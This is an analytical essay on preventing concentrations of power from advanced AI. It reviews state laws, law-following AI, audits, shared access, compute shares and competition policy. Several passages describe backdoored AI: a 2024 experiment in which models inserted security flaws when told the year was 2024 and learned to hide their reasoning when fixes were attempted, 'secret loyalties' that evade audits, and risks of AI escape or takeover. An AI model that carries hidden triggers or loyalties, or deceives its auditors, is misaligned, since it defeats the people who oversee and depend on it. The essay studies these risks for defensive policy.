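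The penalties under New York's RAISE Act are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would cost them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that the final act is narrower and less punitive than the version the legislature passed in June 2025.

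State laws give outsiders information they need to object, but do little to divide power. They define a catastrophic risk mainly as one that could cause about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that secretly trained its model to favour its chief executive would probably have nothing to report until the model caused harm on that scale.

### Who gains when legislatures are slow

When events speed up, power tends to move to officials who can act alone. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market with a single letter, while Congress has still not set rules for frontier models. Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency, as Congress did in March 2020 when it passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19. But legislators in a hurry vote on whatever draft is ready and often leave the details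 to the executive. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that people could also lose trust in democracy if institutions fail to adapt in time.

AI might help institutions move faster. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could adjust regulations as conditions change and help governments consult millions of people at once. But they also cite an experiment in which a tax department used software to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the software had correctly flagged firms that did not exist, but the department acted on the results slowly and inconsistently because it had no procedure for doing so. Drafting laws and detecting fraud are the easy parts to automate. Much of the time it takes to pass a law is spent on bargaining between people who want different things, and a faster draft does not settle their disagreement.

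Legislators can partly avoid the problem by deciding in advance what will trigger a requirement. Illinois could have required audits as soon as a model passed a test of its ability to do AI research, instead of waiting until 2028. New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, which an office can usually change faster than a legislature can change a law. Both approaches depend on measuring AI's abilities well, and a company might train its models to score just below the threshold.

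### A state too strong, or too weak

A government that moved faster could also be more dangerous. Bullock and colleagues build on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and neither overwhelms the other. They call a state that society cannot restrain a "despotic Leviathan" and a state too weak to keep order or protect rights an "absent Leviathan." The corridor lies between the two, where the state and society have to keep growing stronger together.

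*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) had AI models score the power of state and society through several countries' histories. By these scores, China leaves the corridor after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as their states become dominant, state and society both stay weak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the United States ends inside the corridor. This matches the book, but the models may have learned the book's conclusions from their training data, so the scores illustrate the theory more than they test it. The paper also wrongly places Mobutu's rule in Congo before independence in 1960, although he seized power in 1965.

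AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments can tax and regulate only what they can see, and AI would let them see much more. But people could use AI to create false identities or complicated chains of companies, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government could track. Bullock and colleagues point to India, where electronic payments helped shrink the black market while cryptocurrencies gave criminals new ways to launder money.

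Better detection can make an ordinary law oppressive. In 2022 Tesla recalled software that let its cars roll slowly past stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this and police usually ignore it, but regulators could see that the software did it by design. Bullock and colleagues think such cases might push legislators to repair laws that work only because nobody fully enforces them. Those repairs would take years, and until then the government could choose whom to punish.

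A country could suffer from both dangers at once. Its government might read every citizen's messages and still be unable to refuse a demand from the company whose AI does the reading. The corridor is a poor guide to this case because the company and the citizens both count as part of society.

### AI as a separate centre of power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) divide society into people, the state, enterprises and AI, and ask how each can check the others. Citizens can vote out a government or strike against an employer, but their main check on AI is to refuse to use it. The paper treats AI as a separate actor because of what AI does, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans with little human involvement. It does not argue that AI is conscious or should have rights.

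One of its examples is the algorithm that assigned grades to British students in 2020, after their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm marked down many students from disadvantaged schools. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that officials who fail can regain people's trust by explaining themselves and reforming, but an algorithm can't. However, the government dropped the grades within days because students protested and ministers feared the consequences. Ordinary political pressure worked because everyone knew which ministers were responsible.

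Treating AI as a separate power could help its owners avoid blame. If a bank's AI refuses loans on the bank's instructions, the bank is exercising the power. The idea is more useful when nobody's instructions led to the result, as in a gradual loss of influence, because a regulator looking for a guilty person would find nobody.

Some of the paper's remedies suit slow legislatures. Under a sunset clause, an AI system's authority to make certain decisions would end on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it. If they failed to act, people would get the power back. This works only if people can still make those decisions themselves. A parliament that had forgotten how to write a budget would probably renew the system's authority every time. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also suggest letting communities veto AI systems in their area and banning AI from decisions such as criminal sentencing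 and asylum. A ban would keep some people practiced at making those decisions, but those decisions would be slower and sometimes worse.

### Balance instead of dispersal

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) argues that power should be balanced, which need not mean spreading it as widely as possible. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which studies how a free society should adapt to AI. He writes in a personal capacity, but his employer is one of the companies whose power is in question.

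Ball takes his model from the founders of the United States, who tried to set ambitious people and institutions against one another and often described this in terms of Newton's physics. He compares a balanced society to a solar system, in which moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. This is an odd comparison for divided power, because the Sun has more than 99% of the solar system's mass. His standard is that no actor or small group should be able to dominate the rest, but no malicious individual should be able to harm thousands of people easily either.

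Ball wants people to keep broad control over the AI they use, even if that means somewhat less security and growth, and he supports collective action only against a small category of serious risks. He thinks people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings, but if an AI system threatens someone's safety or property, investigators should be able to trace its actions to a responsible person or organisation. He accepts that these principles conflict. Records that could identify a criminal could also identify a dissident, so much would depend on who had access to them.

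Ball argues convincingly against complete dispersal, but he does not answer the hardest questions. He says no oligopoly should control the economy, and three companies currently lead in AI. He does not say how many there should be or what OpenAI should give up.

Ball borrows a warning from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper, would stop people who wanted power. A proposal for dividing power therefore has to give somebody the means to resist them. Its merits also depend on who could cancel it, who would check that it was working, and whether it would make an accident or an attack more likely.

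### AI that obeys the law over its owner

*Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. The law would give agents legal duties without making them legal persons, so that courts could decide whether an agent had broken it. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before giving an AI agent any official power, governments should verify that it obeys the law, even when its user tells it not to.

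AI agents that refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that people get from soldiers and officials who do the same. A president would have to change the law before using these agents against his opponents, which would take votes and alert the public. In a dictatorship, though, the dictator writes the law, and the agents would enforce it more strictly than people do.

The law also leaves gaps. Davidson and colleagues point out that building a secret loyalty into a model may not be illegal, so developers would need to prohibit it separately. Where the law is unclear, a model could try to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give those people hidden power. It could instead predict how a committee or court would rule, but if every military robot deferred completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup.

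Davidson and colleagues suggest simpler limits for armies. Autonomous weapons could be barred from firing on a country's own citizens at home, groups of them could answer to different officers, and they could have an off switch that works without the AI's cooperation. These limits require less legal judgement, though an enemy would try hard to get control of the off switch.

Anyone who can retrain an AI model can remove its respect for the law. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into AI. A government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, but it can switch suppliers, as the Department of War did after its dispute with Anthropic. A president can also cancel an executive order with a signature. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes an order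 that already requires the US government's AI to be truthful and politically neutral, and suggests making this requirement a law.

Several independent teams could verify that a model obeys the law by trying to persuade it to break the law in many different situations. This behaviour has little downside for safety, since an AI that respects the law is also less likely to steal, hack or seize power for itself. However, it might refuse a lawful order by mistake, which could be disastrous in a war. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call the technology only "plausibly desirable", which seems appropriately cautious.

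### Audits that the president does not control

Testing a model's behaviour may not reveal a secret loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour taught the models to hide their reasoning.

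Good auditors would therefore need a model's weights, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend giving different teams control of different stages of development, and having several people review all the code. A company can record a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short code calculated from its weights. If anyone later changes the weights, the fingerprint will no longer match. This check would detect tampering after training but not a loyalty inserted during it.

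The Foundation for American Innovation is most concerned about who audits frontier models. Every US institution now able to do so belongs to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for models that favour a company or a foreign state, but no reason to look for models that favour the president. Companies depend on the executive for chip export licences and government contracts, so they might try to please it even without orders. An evaluator with enough access to check a model also has a chance to influence how the model behaves.

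The foundation proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which already investigates federal spending. The president appoints the head of that office but cannot dismiss him. Congress could refuse to fund an AI system that failed an audit, which would give it leverage it now lacks. But a Congress loyal to the president might abolish the evaluator or cut its budget. Until Congress acts, independent researchers could start by evaluating the commercial models that members of Congress already use.

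*Secretly loyal AIs* calls the problem of secret loyalties "very tractable" and predicts that the main difficulty will be getting people to know about and use the available defences. That may be true of narrow loyalties with a fixed trigger, but nobody has shown that auditors can find a broad loyalty in a model that is better at deception than they are at detecting it.

The same audits would help against AI takeover. A participant in the online discussion of the report by Davidson and colleagues said that governments might demand many more audits out of fear of human plotters. The main drawback is that giving more people access to the weights increases the risk of theft. Auditors could reduce that risk by working on the company's own computers.

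### The same advice for both sides

Suppose a president uses the best AI available to write a 2,000-page emergency bill, with a clause that postpones an election, and asks Congress to pass it within two days. The opposition could not read the bill carefully in time, but with an equally good AI it could find the clause in minutes.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI that is good at strategy, persuasion and political analysis with the public where possible. If that is too dangerous, they would give it at least to the executive, legislators from all major parties, outside auditors and many of the developer's staff. They would give far fewer people access to AI that can design weapons, under the supervision of several government bodies. They would give hacking tools first to people defending important systems.

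Wider access to a dangerous AI system makes it harder for one person to gain an overwhelming advantage, but each additional user could misuse the system or lose control of it. If each institution with access had an independent 1% chance per year of letting the system escape, the annual risk of an escape would be 1% with one institution, about 5% with five and about 63% with a hundred. Most of the protection against a coup probably comes from the first few independent institutions, which supports sharing dangerous systems with several institutions but not with everyone.

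The president could undermine the arrangement by classifying the model or withholding security clearances, and the supplier could close Congress's account. A law guaranteeing access would help, and running a copy on its own computers would protect Congress more. Representatives of both parties could check the usage records. They would also need to check how much compute each branch had, since a president with a million copies of a model would have a large advantage over a committee with ten.

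### Selling whatever a company uses itself

Cotra would let companies use a model internally only if they also offered it for sale. A company could then no longer use an unreleased model to build a secret lead. Governments could test each model, and rivals and customers could use it to defend themselves.

The rule would have severe effects now, because employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly think their strongest models are too unsafe to release. The companies would have to either sell those models or stop using them. Stopping would probably slow AI research and give institutions more time, while selling would spread dangerous abilities. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring a model to pass a safety test before anyone used or sold it.

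A company could try to evade the rule by charging a million dollars a question or by describing its best model as an unfinished experiment. It could also offer the model to everyone but keep most of the compute for itself. Cotra accepts that a third party would have to verify compliance, and its inspectors would need access to the company's computers.

Legislators could repeal the rule, but a president might find it more useful to keep it. In June the government showed that it could block the sale of a model by letter. If companies could use only the models they sold, such a letter would also stop their internal research. The rule would therefore need published standards for blocking a sale and a quick appeal to a court.

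### Keeping several suppliers

Competition policy gives customers, including governments, leverage by making it possible to switch suppliers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that officials in Franklin Roosevelt's administration used antitrust law to limit private power as well as to protect consumers. For AI, this could mean blocking mergers between leading developers, or stopping the owner of the largest data centres from favouring its own model.

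Lawsuits are too slow to keep power divided on their own. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, a judge ruled against the company in August 2024, and he ordered remedies in September 2025. If progress became ten times faster, a case of that length would span almost fifty years of progress at the old pace.

Government purchasing can work faster. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could corrupt them all. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, because five drone makers that used the same model to design their drones might all pass on the same secret loyalty. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose public AI infrastructure, which would give governments and citizens an alternative to the AI companies but would also put another AI system under government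 control.

The executive branch runs most antitrust enforcement and government purchasing, so a president could drop a case against a company that helps the administration or threaten one that criticizes it. Courts can check whether an antitrust case is sound, but they cannot force the government to bring it. Competition also carries a safety risk. Cotra warns that trying to keep several companies level would make the race between them closer and leave less time to make AI safe. As with the choice between one project and three, the best number of companies depends on whether a coup or an accident is the greater danger.

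### Compute that citizens control

If citizens controlled their shares of the "universal basic compute" that Sam Altman favours, they could rent them to companies, lend them to a charity or refuse to let anyone use them. In principle this would replace some of the leverage they had as workers.

A single share would provide very little computing power. Cottier and Bye's estimates imply that the Colossus 2 data centre has computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Dividing that equally among 340 million Americans would give each person less than five minutes a day on one chip. Ten thousand people who pooled their shares could run about 32 chips continuously, enough for a local newspaper or a union to do serious research but not enough to worry a government.

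Citizens would have real leverage only if they held a large part of the national total and could withhold it together. As in a strike, each person would rather collect the rent while others gave theirs up. Organisations like trade unions could help by managing shares for their members and voting on when to withdraw them. As with universal basic capital, the rules would have to stop people from selling their shares.

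The compute would still sit in data centres run by somebody else. A government could alter the register of owners or send soldiers to the buildings, and a company could use chips it claimed were idle. Inspectors could measure how the chips were being used, and operators could divide them among several companies and countries. The chips could also require digital keys held by citizens' organisations. These measures would slow a seizure but probably not stop a determined government. The added safety risk would be fairly low if people could run only models with good safeguards, although whoever approved the models would then have some control over the shares.

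### An AI for everyone

Another way to keep power divided would be to give everyone their own powerful AI. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, distinguishes this from putting one superintelligence under democratic control. A majority that controlled the only superintelligence could use it against a minority, whereas people with their own AIs could each defend their interests.

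The difficulty is that someone would have to build superintelligence first and then choose to share it. Dickens suggests building and sharing it in small steps. Everyone first gets an AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent. The developer then makes a slightly better one, still too weak to defeat all the existing assistants combined, and gives that to everyone too. A developer that kept an improved version for itself would risk a conflict it could not win.

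A simple calculation shows how small the steps would have to be. Suppose the developer controls a share c of all AI compute, and its new model achieves k times as much as the old one with the same compute. If everyone else works together using the old model, the developer is stronger only when

k × c > 1 − c.

A developer with 10% of the compute would need a new model more than nine times as effective as everyone else's to win. With 30%, a model 2.4 times as effective would be enough. With more than half, the developer could win without improving the model at all. Sharing models therefore does little to protect people if one company owns most of the chips. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that billions of people would notice the threat and act together, which would be hard.

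Dickens gives the plan a 1% to 10% chance of solving the problem of the developer that refuses to share, and he doubts that it helps with misuse. If five billion people had an AI able to design a biological weapon, and one in ten million of them wanted to cause mass death, that would be 500 people. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would leave five, which could be enough to cause a catastrophe if defending against a new disease took longer than releasing it.

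Hendrycks and colleagues therefore compare advanced AI chips to uranium and want governments to keep track of them. They also recommend protecting model weights from thieves and training models to refuse dangerous requests. These measures allow many people to use AI through a company's service, where the company can watch for misuse and cut off criminals. But the company can also cut off journalists, and a government can order it to do so.

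An open-weight model on a person's own computer is much harder for anyone to take away, which makes it valuable to dissidents living under a dictator. For the same reason, nobody can recall it after discovering that it helps people make weapons, and users can train away its safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to release open-weight models that lack the most dangerous skills and to offer stronger models through several competing services. Independent testers would have to decide which skills a model lacked, and they might be wrong. General skill in biology or programming is also hard to separate from the ability to do harm.

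Even if the plan worked, it would protect only those who could use an AI. Dickens points out that today's liberal societies have done little for farm animals, and that nobody is likely to give each animal a superintelligent advocate. He also worries that many powerful AI systems with different aims might threaten or fight one another.

He would prefer an international treaty to stop the development of dangerous AI, and he makes a strong argument against his own plan. Taking small steps would require countries to limit the pace of progress, monitor chips and be able to shut down anyone who cheated, and a treaty to pause would need much the same controls. The advantage of wide access is that governments can begin without waiting for a treaty, using today's models, which are already useful for checking official claims and reading legislation.

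### What would survive a determined leader

A leader who already controlled the army, the courts and the AI companies could cancel any of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues still expect the safeguards to help, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Several parties would also have to agree before some safeguards could be removed, and a leader would find it harder to justify removing one that worked well and imposed little burden.

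Law-following AI and independent audits are the best place to start, because they also reduce the risk of AI takeover. Each depends on the other, since outsiders can't rely on a promise that a model obeys the law unless they can check it. Several branches of government should get access to the best advice soon afterwards, before one of them gets far ahead. Compute shares and personal access would give ordinary people more direct leverage, but while a few companies run the data centres, those companies or their government could quickly take that leverage away.

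| Proposal | Leverage it restores | Who could revoke it | Who would verify it | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law over its owner | Refusal of unlawful orders | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model; legislators who change the law | Several independent testing teams | Low; it also restrains misaligned AI |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Buyers and legislators can reject a compromised model | Congress; companies, if no law compels access | An evaluator outside the executive branch | Low; slightly more risk of theft |
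| Access for several branches of government | Opponents can understand and contest a plan in time | A president, through secrecy rules; the supplier | Representatives of all major parties | Moderate; rises with each body that has access |
| Selling any model used internally | Customers and rivals can match the leader | Legislators; a president who can block sales | Inspectors with access to company computers | High if dangerous models go on sale; may improve safety if companies stop using them |
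| Competition policy | Customers can change supplier | The executive branch | Regulators and courts | Moderate; a tighter race |
| Compute shares that citizens control | Citizens can withhold compute together | Whoever controls the data centres or the register | Inspectors who measure chip use | Low if shares run only models with good safeguards |
| Wide personal access | People have their own advice and defence | The service provider; almost nobody, for open-weight models | Independent testers | High for models with dangerous skills |
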